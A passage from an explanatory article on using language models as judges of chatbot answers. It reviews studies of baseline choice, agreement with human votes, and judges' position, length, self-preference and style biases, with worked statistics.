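So the 750 prompts are more than enough to detect a 60–40 difference but too few for 55–45, even with the best baseline. With an average baseline, a test that also uses the size of each win needs about 930 prompts to detect the 55–45 difference, compared with 1,143 for the simple test.

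Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the baseline matters about as much as the judge. Going from the worst judge to the best raised tau with Chatbot Arena by 0.18, while going from the worst baseline to the best raised it by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. The comparison is a bit unfair because the best and worst of 22 baselines will tend to be further apart by chance than the best and worst of five judges. Some of the differences between baselines look like chance. With Qwen3 32B as the baseline, the ranking was closer to Chatbot Arena than the one from all pairs, which had a tau of only 0.50 despite using far more comparisons. The poor results for o3 are more convincing because it came last by both measures with DeepSeek-V3 and there is a clear explanation.

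They advise doing without a shared baseline where possible. Three models can be compared directly with each other, which takes as many comparisons as testing all three against an outside baseline. For ranking more models, they recommend avoiding the strongest and weakest models as the baseline and testing candidates on a few prompts first. In their tests, ten prompts were enough to show which baselines would be uninformative.

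A baseline also becomes less suitable over time. When Li and colleagues published their leaderboard of more than 50 models, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 ranked 17th, well away from both ends. It would lose nearly every comparison with the models of late 2026, and o3-mini has the same problem against the current leaders.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Using one baseline also assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. But given three answers about the blood-stained shirt, a judge might prefer A to B because it is shorter, B to C because it is more accurate, and C to A because it gives more detail. A prompt that lists several factors without ranking them allows such cycles.

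*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looks for contradictory preferences in AlpacaEval, using 20 models and two judges. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the paper averages the results. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences among three models of clearly different strength were contradictory on 4.0% of the instructions, compared with 8.5% for three similar models. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was between 21% and 23% whichever models were involved.

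Sensitivity to answer order explains many of these cases but not all of them. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were sometimes circular even when none of the three depended on the order. Averaging both orders gave it 17% to 44% fewer contradictions than picking an order at random, which is a good reason to run the judge twice. Arena-Hard's prompt takes two other precautions that made circular preferences more common. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict made it less sensitive to order but produced more circular preferences, and allowing ties also produced more of them.

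Most of these contradictions disappear in the overall win rates. Xu and colleagues found no circles among the win rates of the 20 models, but the rates didn't fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, so they should have done equally well against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o won 68% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 72%.

Small gaps like this can change a ranking when models are close together. The team used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models had the same rank every time. This test is very strict, since two neighboring models fail it if they swap places even once. When rankings from two baselines were compared at a time, an average of 61% of the models kept their exact rank.

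Xu and colleagues suggest a round-robin tournament, in which every model plays every other and the Bradley-Terry model combines the results. This raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.81 to 0.85. With scores corrected for answer length, the tournament raised it from 0.95 to 0.96, so the length correction helped much more than the tournament.

A full tournament also requires many matches, because a new model has to be matched against every model already on the leaderboard. The team's shorter version chooses each opponent according to the ratings so far, much like a Swiss-system chess tournament. On a leaderboard of 20 models, a new model would need five opponents instead of 19, and in the team's tests the rankings matched Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from a full tournament.

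## How often the judge agrees with people

Agreement between a judge and people can mean two things. *Answer-level agreement* is how often they prefer the same answer to a single question. *Model-level agreement* is how closely the judge's ranking of whole models matches a ranking from human votes. A judge that often picks the wrong answer may still put the models in the right order, as long as its mistakes don't favor any model in particular.

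### Agreement on single answers

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of questions on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. Some of that agreement is luck. If both chose between two answers at random, they would agree half the time, or a third of the time if a tie were a third, equally likely verdict.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

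Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the judge and the person each kept their overall share of each verdict but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. With two equally common verdicts, chance agreement is 50%, so 58% agreement gives a kappa of 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16. Lushtaku and colleagues measured the same kappa for the Arena-Hard prompt.

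Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is much more common than the others. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge checked whether descriptions in 105 AI responses were faithful, and it called all of them faithful. The researchers had labeled 102 faithful and three inaccurate, so the judge agreed with them 97% of the time. Its kappa is 0, because 97% is also the agreement expected by chance from a judge that always says "faithful". With only three inaccurate responses, a single different verdict could have changed kappa a lot, so the researchers also looked at the individual disagreements.

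Many studies leave out ties, which raises both the measured agreement and the agreement expected by chance. Judges also differ in how readily they declare a tie, and *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, notes that this affects kappa as well as the raw percentage. Two published agreement figures are therefore hard to compare unless ties were handled the same way in both.

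### The MT-Bench human study

Zheng and colleagues collected answers to all 80 MT-Bench questions from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers in pairs. Each person judged at least 20 randomly chosen questions, voting after each of the two turns, and earned $20 for 20 questions. Voters could skip up to five questions, and they could look at a reference solution for some questions, such as those on mathematics.

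This produced about 3,000 votes. GPT-4's verdicts counted as ties if they changed with the order of the answers. For the first turn, the researchers found:

| Who is compared | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 comparing pairs, and a person | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 grading answers separately, and a person | 60% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% |

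The well-known result that GPT-4 agrees with people more often than people agree with each other comes from the last column. That column excludes every comparison in which either side chose a tie, which is 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4's pairwise verdicts and a person's vote. The published percentages imply that both sides chose a tie in about a third of those 484. When two people's votes were compared and at least one was a tie, both were ties roughly a quarter of the time.

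When ties are included, GPT-4 agrees with people more often than two people agree with each other by three percentage points, down from four without ties. On the second turn, GPT-4 agrees with people 66% of the time, and two people agree with each other 67% of the time. If the three verdicts were equally common, 66% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.49.

The second row is the most relevant to MT-Bench scores, because the benchmark uses single-answer grading. To compare these grades with the votes, the researchers counted the higher-graded answer as the winner. GPT-4 gave more ties this way, and agreed with people slightly less often than people agreed with each other.

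### Why agreement between two people is a low bar

Zheng and colleagues point out that these figures are hard to compare, because a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose three people vote A, A and B on the same question. Only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, so human agreement is one in three. If GPT-4 also votes A, it agrees with two of the three people.

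The researchers estimated the highest agreement a judge could reach by comparing individual votes with the majority vote on each question, since no judge can agree with more voters than the majority verdict does. On the first turn, individual votes matched the majority 81% of the time when ties were counted and 90% when they were excluded. GPT-4 fell 15 percentage points below that limit with ties (66%) and 5 points below it without them (85%).

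Even this limit may be too high. Judging by the counts, each comparison received only about 1.6 votes on average, and a person who votes alone always agrees with the "majority". With more voters per comparison, the limit would probably be lower and GPT-4 would be closer to it.

Votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors follow their own preferences, offer a partial check on whether the nearly identical instructions for voters and GPT-4 raised these figures. The team had GPT-4 and two weaker models judge about 3,000 single-turn comparisons from the site:

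| Judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Comparisons left without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 of 3,066 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 of 3,061 |
| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% | 1,475 of 3,062 |

GPT-4 did about as well here as on MT-Bench, so the shared instructions probably didn't make much difference. The comparison isn't exact, because the questions and some of the models were different.

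The table also shows that leaving out ties can make a weak judge look better. GPT-3.5 and Claude were about ten points behind GPT-4 with ties included, but only three or four points behind without them. They changed their verdicts more often than GPT-4 when the answers swapped places, and those comparisons counted as ties. Leaving out ties therefore removed many of the cases in which these judges were unreliable.

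Agreement also depends on which models are being compared. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time on the most evenly matched models and almost 100% on the most unequal ones. The six models in the study had MT-Bench scores from 2.61 for LLaMA-13B to 8.99 for GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy. A developer choosing between two similar models should expect agreement closer to 70%.

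When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers sometimes showed them its explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better. But voters saw an argument for only one side, and some may have given up a good choice because the explanation sounded convincing.

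### Arena-Hard and the human rankings

Li and colleagues tested Arena-Hard at the level of whole models. One of their measures was Spearman correlation, which has this formula:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n³ − n)

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. With 20 models, swapping two neighbors lowers the correlation by only 0.0015. Spearman correlation also ignores error margins, so a benchmark can have a high correlation even if most of the gaps between its models are too small to trust.

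The researchers therefore added two measures that use the 95% ranges from bootstrapping. *Separability* is the share of model pairs whose ranges don't overlap. *Confidence agreement* compares the benchmark with Chatbot Arena by averaging a score over the model pairs. A pair scores 1 if the benchmark and Chatbot Arena both separate the two models and rank them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but rank them in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them.

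A third measure, the *Brier score*, accounts for the level of confidence in the benchmark's prediction for each pair of models. If the benchmark assigns a 90% probability to the better model, the penalty is 0.1², or 0.01. If it assigns only 60%, the penalty is 0.4², or 0.16. Lower scores are better, and confident wrong predictions get the largest penalties.

The test used 20 leading models that were on both the Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval leaderboards on 13 April 2024. The results for Arena-Hard v0.1, MT-Bench and the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

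| Measure | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence agreement | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Spearman correlation | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The three benchmarks do almost equally well on Spearman correlation. A model's position on Arena-Hard typically differed from its position on Chatbot Arena by about 2.1 places, compared with 2.6 for MT-Bench. The benchmarks differed much more in how many pairs of models they could separate. MT-Bench rarely produced a confident ranking that was the opposite of the human one, but it did not clearly separate most pairs.

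The reported figures for confidence agreement don't quite fit the definition. A pair that the benchmark can't separate gets no points, so the average over all pairs can't be higher than separability, but the reported figures are higher for both Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The researchers probably averaged only over the pairs that Chatbot Arena could separate. This doesn't change the order of the benchmarks, but 90.9% shouldn't be read as a share of all 190 pairs.

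All figures in the table use Chatbot Arena's ranking for English prompts. When Li and colleagues instead compared Arena-Hard with the ranking for hard English prompts, which are more like its own questions, confidence agreement rose to 98.6% and Spearman correlation to 96.7%. The 98.6% correlation in the paper's abstract is a different result, from rankings adjusted for style.

These numbers are from 2024 and cover models as far apart as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, which are easy to rank. Kendall's tau between Arena-Hard and the English ranking was 0.80. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments with v2.0, the average for one judge was only 0.48. The judge, the prompts and the models were different, so the drop has several possible causes, but the high correlations of 2024 don't carry over to every later version.

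### Why wrong verdicts can still give the right ranking

Suppose people prefer a model's answers to the baseline's 75% of the time. The judge agrees with people on only 65% of prompts, and it is equally likely to make a mistake whichever answer they prefer. There are no ties. The model then wins in two ways. The judge correctly gives it 65% of the prompts on which people prefer it, and mistakenly gives it 35% of the others:

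0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.575

The judge measures a win rate of 57.5% instead of 75%, but it still puts the right model ahead. With 500 prompts and independent mistakes, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so the measured rate is 3.4 standard errors above 50%. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, even though the judge's kappa would be only 0.24.

This judge shrinks every lead to 30% of its true size. A model that people prefer 60% of the time wins 53% of the judge's comparisons, so the two models stay in the right order, but small differences become harder to detect. On 500 prompts, a measured win rate of 53% is only 1.3 standard errors above half, and reaching two standard errors would take about 1,100 prompts. Using more prompts can make up for a judge's random mistakes.

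More prompts don't help if the mistakes lean toward one model. Suppose a model writes long answers that the judge likes too much. People prefer this model only 45% of the time. When they do, the judge agrees 90% of the time, but when they prefer the other model, it agrees only 70% of the time. The measured win rate is:

0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.57

This judge agrees with people on 79% of prompts, much more often than the judge in the first example, but it puts the wrong model ahead. That model's win rate is 3.2 standard errors above half on 500 prompts and ten standard errors above half on 5,000, so adding prompts only makes the wrong result look more certain.

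### A test with five judges

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested how well averaging works with current judges. They used 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles from 2025 between nine models, and in each battle a human had picked a clear winner. Five judges compared each pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

The researchers then looked at 23 pairs of models for which the human win rate was at least ten percentage points from 50%. For each pair, they drew repeated random samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts. They considered a pair resolved if, for at least one of these sizes, at least 95% of the samples put the same model ahead as the human votes did.

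| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Spearman correlation with human ranking | Pairs not resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.97 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 6 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 8 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.22 | 16 of 23 |

The first two judges had low kappas, but averaging 25 verdicts was enough to resolve 22 of the 23 pairs. Resolving eight of the pairs with human votes took samples of 50 or more. So on most pairs, a verdict from one of these judges was less noisy than a vote from a random visitor.

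For the other three, many pairs remained unresolved even with the largest samples. GPT-6 Luna scored Anthropic's models about 25 points higher than the voters did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and more verdicts can't remove that kind of error. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so the result may reflect this setting more than the model.

Before the experiment, Han and Kim predicted that the judges would disagree with people on single answers but rank the models well, with a median Kendall's tau above 0.8. The median was 0.67, but with only nine models, a few swapped pairs change tau a lot.

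The low kappas are also hard to interpret because the human votes contained no ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. The judges gave ties in 12% to 22% of battles. Each battle also had only one voter, whose choice may have been unusual. Opus and Sonnet are more capable than Haiku but agreed less with the voters. The researchers suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but they didn't test this.

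Combining several judges helps only if their biases differ. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed 60.6% of the time.

### Judges that rarely call a tie

MT-Bench's voters did declare ties, though they often disagreed about them. Newer judges may rarely declare ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) studied 5,103 single-turn battles from Search Arena, a version of Chatbot Arena for models that can search the web. They were mainly interested in a method that checks answers for individual facts, but they also used GPT-4.1 as an ordinary judge. Its prompt was similar to MT-Bench's, with an extra instruction to declare a tie if both answers cited the same sources and said nearly the same thing.

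People called 32% of these battles a tie or said both answers were bad, while GPT-4.1 called a tie in only 4.25%. When people did pick a winner, GPT-4.1 made the same choice in 2,298 of 3,475 battles, or 66%, and chose the other answer in 1,102.

By these figures, GPT-4.1 agreed with people slightly less than half the time when all three verdicts are counted, with a kappa of about 0.21. That is well below the 64% that GPT-4 reached on Arena votes in 2023. The difference does not show that judges have become worse, because the answers came from different models and people were probably choosing between more similar ones. GPT-4.1 also saw each pair in only one order, so a verdict that depended on the order stayed in the data as a win for one side. The 2023 test counted such verdicts as ties.

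A judge that misses ties does not always distort a leaderboard. If it picks at random between equally good answers, the extra wins cancel out, but if it tends to pick the longer answer, models that write longer answers collect more of those wins.

### Newer judges and the old MT-Bench votes

Researchers still use the MT-Bench votes from 2023 to test judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on 2,391 of these comparisons. The judges ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to leading models of early 2026. They agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51.

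The researchers attribute this gap to chance agreement. However, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 if there were three equally common verdicts, and 0.70 if there were only two. The percentages leave out comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappas apparently include them, so ties probably explain much of the gap. Ties also explain the difference between GPT-4's 85% and 66% in the original study.

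Better models have barely improved these results. GPT-4's 66% in 2023 was equivalent to a kappa of about 0.49, and the best of the 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.51. This is probably because the voters disagreed with each other so often, and a judge can't match two people who voted differently on the same question.

Norman and colleagues found much larger differences on JudgeBench, a set of 350 questions in which the labels are meant to reflect which answer is objectively correct:

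| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.39 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o agrees with the MT-Bench votes almost as often as Claude Opus 4.6 does, but it is far worse at recognizing correct answers. A developer who chose a judge by this agreement would learn little about whether it can check a calculation. Built-in reasoning was turned off in these tests, so some of the judges that have it may do better in normal use.

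### Agreement on other kinds of judgment

A judge that agrees with people on one task may not agree with them on another. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compiled JUDGE-BENCH (separate from JudgeBench), a collection of 20 datasets with human ratings. The datasets cover many areas, including grammar, translation, summaries and safety, but not pairwise preferences. The team tested 11 models, mostly using the human raters' original instructions as the judge prompt.

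GPT-4o did best on average, with a kappa of 0.28 where raters chose a category and a Spearman correlation of 0.50 where they gave a grade. But its kappas ranged from 0.84 on an instruction-following dataset to −0.24, which is less agreement than chance would give, on a dataset about safety in conversations. People also disagreed a lot about the safety dataset, where an individual rater's kappa with the combined human ratings was only 0.27. Models sometimes refused to answer questions about safety, and the researchers replaced the missing verdicts with random ones, which may have lowered the scores further.

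On datasets with grades, all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. The researchers suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which language models also pick up on, while experts apply stricter standards from their field. They call this speculative, but if it is right, a judge tested on votes from the general public could seem more reliable than a doctor or an engineer would find it. The models also agreed with people less about machine-generated texts than about human-written ones, which is a weakness in a method used mainly to grade chatbots.

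### Consistency is not agreement

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still disagree with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models that run locally, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models graded 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, using the same rubric. Nine people graded the same answers.

Llama gave the same grade all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did for 92.3%. But the Pearson correlation between their grades and the average human grade was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Llama's grades were also 23 points too high on average, compared with about 10 for Qwen.

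Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain this. The average correlation between two raters was 0.967, which is very high for open-ended grading. All the answers came from a very small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and many were probably so bad that people easily agreed on them. Both judges are also old, so the study gives little evidence of how well current models would do.

The opposite problem appears in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of answers about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Three LLM judges agreed moderately with each other on how comprehensive the answers were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 (a measure similar to kappa that works with grades and more than two raters). The three human raters had an alpha of only 0.09. Each LLM judge's correlation with the average human grade was between 0.16 and 0.33.

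The study concludes that the judges follow their own pattern rather than human judgment. That may be true, but the human raters agree so little that their average is a poor standard, and even an excellent judge would have trouble matching it.

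## What sways the judge besides correctness

Using more prompts averages out a judge's random mistakes, but it can't remove a consistent bias toward the answer shown first, the longer answer or the judge's own writing. Researchers have tested language models for all three biases since 2023. The best current judges barely favor either position. The evidence on length and self-preference is harder to interpret because the results depend on how researchers measure each bias.

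### Position

Zheng and colleagues designed a deliberately hard test of position bias. They had GPT-3.5 answer the first turn of every MT-Bench question twice, which produced 80 pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
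| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

Claude-v1's bias toward the first answer came partly from the labels. After the assistants were renamed, it gave the same verdict 56.2% of the time when the answers were swapped, and it leaned toward the second answer instead. It had apparently favored the name "Assistant A", despite an instruction in the prompt not to favor names.

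When two answers are similar, a tie is often fair. GPT-4 was more consistent when the answers differed more. It gave the same verdict in both answer orders in 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, and in 98.8% of those between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B. Position bias is therefore most harmful when comparing models of similar strength, which developers most need help telling apart.

GPT-4's consistency also varied by subject. It was consistent in 86% of cases in mathematics and coding, but only 44% in science and technology, 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities. These figures seem to combine five versions of the prompt, since ten questions judged with one prompt could only give multiples of 10%. Consistent verdicts weren't always correct, because GPT-4 often accepted wrong answers in mathematics.

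Norman and colleagues showed newer judges MT-Bench pairs in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. GPT-4's results in the 2023 test work out to a gap of roughly 12.5 points, though the answers in each of those pairs were much more alike.

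A newer or more expensive judge may still be swayed. The researchers had predicted gaps below five points for three models built to reason before answering, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 3.8, had one that small. Repeating the test doesn't expose the problem, because Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts every time.

A small gap only means that a judge has little overall preference for the first or second position. A judge that favored whichever answer came first on half of the close pairs, and whichever came second on the other half, would have a gap of zero. Benchmarks that run both orders already cancel most of this preference, leaving mainly noise on close pairs.

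### Length and formatting

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias by padding answers without adding information. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list, and put the rephrased version in front of the original, so that each point appeared twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer.

Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All three correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical, so the weaker judges could recognize an exact copy but usually not a paraphrase.

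Padding is usually less blatant than this. A longer answer normally adds some content, like the warning about heat in the blood-stained shirt example, and the judge has to decide whether that content is worth the extra words.

Norman and colleagues looked at ordinary answers instead. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for each of their 21 judges, and they conclude that length bias has become much smaller since 2023. Values this close to zero are a little surprising, because even a fair judge would often pick the longer answer if good answers tend to be more detailed. The measure also combines many kinds of pairs, so a judge could reward padding in some and punish rambling in others, and the two effects would cancel out. A test that changes the length and keeps the content fixed would be more convincing.

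Formatting still affects some judges. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) used language models to produce variants of Arena-Hard answers with nearly the same meaning. The scores generally changed a fair amount, and some of the four judges were much more sensitive than others. But none of the four, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, was a leading model in 2026.

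### Self-preference

A judge may give its own answers high marks because it is biased or because the answers are good. Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that judges gave each model with those from human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. The team concluded that it had too little data to determine whether the judges were biased toward their own answers. A controlled experiment would require rewriting one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality, which they considered hard.

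On Arena-Hard v0.1, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, OpenAI's models ranked slightly higher on average than they did with human voters, and Anthropic's ranked lower. Adding Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge reduced these shifts. The shifts are consistent with self-preference, but they could also have occurred because GPT-4 Turbo rewarded something that OpenAI's models happened to do well.

Later studies try to separate a judge's bias toward its own answers from the quality of those answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score that a judge gives its own answer with a "gold" judgment, which stands in for the answer's true quality, and counts only the difference as bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) looks at cases where the judge's own answer is wrong. On a hard question, a judge may pick a wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong, whoever wrote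 it. The study therefore measures how much more often a judge picks its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from another model of similar ability.

Controlling for such confounding factors can make apparent self-preference disappear, as it did in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), which tested ten recent models. Before any controls, Kimi K2.6 gave its own answers an average score of 4.88 and other models' answers 3.79. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored their own answers clearly higher, while Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored theirs clearly lower. The other five showed no statistically clear difference.

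*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers from November, came to the opposite conclusion. It compares the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank a panel of other judges gave the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than the panel did. The effect remained after adjustments for position and generous scoring, and it persisted in seven of the eight judges without the rubric. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the effect by about 8%.

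These results may be compatible. A doctor who thinks drug A is the best treatment will prescribe it and will also mark down a colleague who chose drug B. Likewise, a model judges medical answers by the same beliefs it used to write its own. It would then rank its own answer higher than the panel did, without recognizing its writing or being influenced by who wrote each answer, which would explain why revealing the authors changed so little. The panel could also be wrong where the model is right. The practical problem for a benchmark is the same, though, because a judge is unlikely to notice a mistake it would make itself.

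The judges in the medical study favored answers from other models in their family about as much as they favored their own answers. This could affect Arena-Hard v2.0, where the default judge, GPT-4.1, and the baseline for hard prompts, o3-mini, both come from OpenAI. If GPT-4.1 favors OpenAI's models, every model from another company starts at a disadvantage. Similarly, the official leaderboard's judge, Gemini 2.5, and the creative-writing baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, both come from Google. But not every judge favors its own family, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna leaned toward Anthropic's models in Han and Kim's test.

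### Which criteria go with the overall verdict

Even a judge without these biases might care more about how an answer sounds than about whether it is right. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, rewrote Arena-Hard's prompt so that the judge had to compare the answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict:

- **Correctness:** the facts are right, and the answer follows the instructions.
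- **Completeness:** it contains everything the reader needs to understand it.
- **Safety:** it leaves out anything illegal or harmful.
- **Conciseness:** it doesn't ramble.
- **Style:** the wording is varied and friendly, without needless lists, generic introductions or pat summaries.

The prompt also told the judge not to favor longer answers and not to let one criterion influence another. Four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then scored a group of mostly small models. The researchers calculated how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores:

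| Criterion | Average Pearson correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges implicitly give the most weight to style and completeness. They say this helps explain how a model with only 8 billion parameters could rank above GPT-4, since its answers were "verbose, didactic, blandly polite".

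However, the correlations can't show which criterion the judge used. Correctness also has a high correlation, and a model that writes well usually gets more facts right. A judge may also form a general impression of an answer and then give it a style score to match. An analysis in the paper's appendix of 12,000 GPT-4o verdicts supports this, because the scores for correctness, completeness and style largely rose and fell together.

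A second experiment tested the judge more directly. The researchers altered all the answers of their highest-scoring model in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again:

| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| More repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and rude | 96% |

The researchers see this as evidence that the judge penalizes an unusual tone far more than a serious error. But the changes differed greatly in size. One answer gave about a page of advice on building a chatbot that answers questions from spreadsheets and PDF files. The wrong version changed a single sentence to recommend inconsistent formatting for the data, while the sarcastic version was sarcastic in almost every line. Many people would miss the error but object to the sarcasm. Even so, 13% is a small penalty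 when every answer contains a planted error.

The penalty for repetitive wording was only 8%, even though the prompt's definition of style includes a varied vocabulary. If style in that sense decided the verdict, the penalty should have been much larger. The "style" scores in the first experiment were therefore probably closer to a general impression.

The large penalty for short answers seems to conflict with Norman and colleagues' results, where GPT-4o mini's correlation with length was only 0.01. Shortening the answers removed explanations and tips along with the padding, so the judge may have penalized the loss of content rather than the shorter length. The correlation may also fail to detect a real preference for long answers.

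Some attempts to impress the judge backfired. Adding genuine references to a model's answers cut the model's score by almost half, and GPT-4o mini often called the references unnecessary. But judges have given high scores to replies with no real content.

### Comparison with tests of knowledge and safety

If judges reward presentation, their scores should have only a loose connection to tests with known answers. Feuer and colleagues compared the scores of eight leading models on Arena-Hard, Chatbot Arena and two collections of such tests, HELM and LiveBench:

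| Comparison | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena and HELM | 0.68 |
| Chatbot Arena and LiveBench | 0.65 |
| Arena-Hard and LiveBench | 0.51 |
| Arena-Hard and HELM | 0.40 |

With only eight models, these correlations are rough, and the abstract's claim that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures is too strong. The human votes also correlated less with the tests than the tests did with each other, so the judge isn't the only cause of the weak correlations.

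The team also combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which has separate scores for knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used it to study direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The scores of two Llama models before and after this training were:

| Model | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
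|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, before | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu, after | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie, before | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, after | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

Both models more than doubled their Arena-Hard scores while their knowledge declined slightly, so the higher scores did not reflect greater knowledge. The models may still have become better chatbots, since a model can learn to explain itself more clearly without learning new facts.

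The judge also seems to have a general preference that has little to do with the subject. Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking hardly changed. This is hard to reconcile with Arena-Hard's own experiments, in which the choice of questions greatly affected agreement with human voters. The Reddit test used mostly small models that differed in their training, which may have made them easier to rank on any subject.

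### How far verdicts follow the stated criteria

In a follow-up on Arena-Hard, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own scores on the five criteria. They call this *schematic adherence*. They fitted a formula that predicts the overall verdict from the separate scores:

overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

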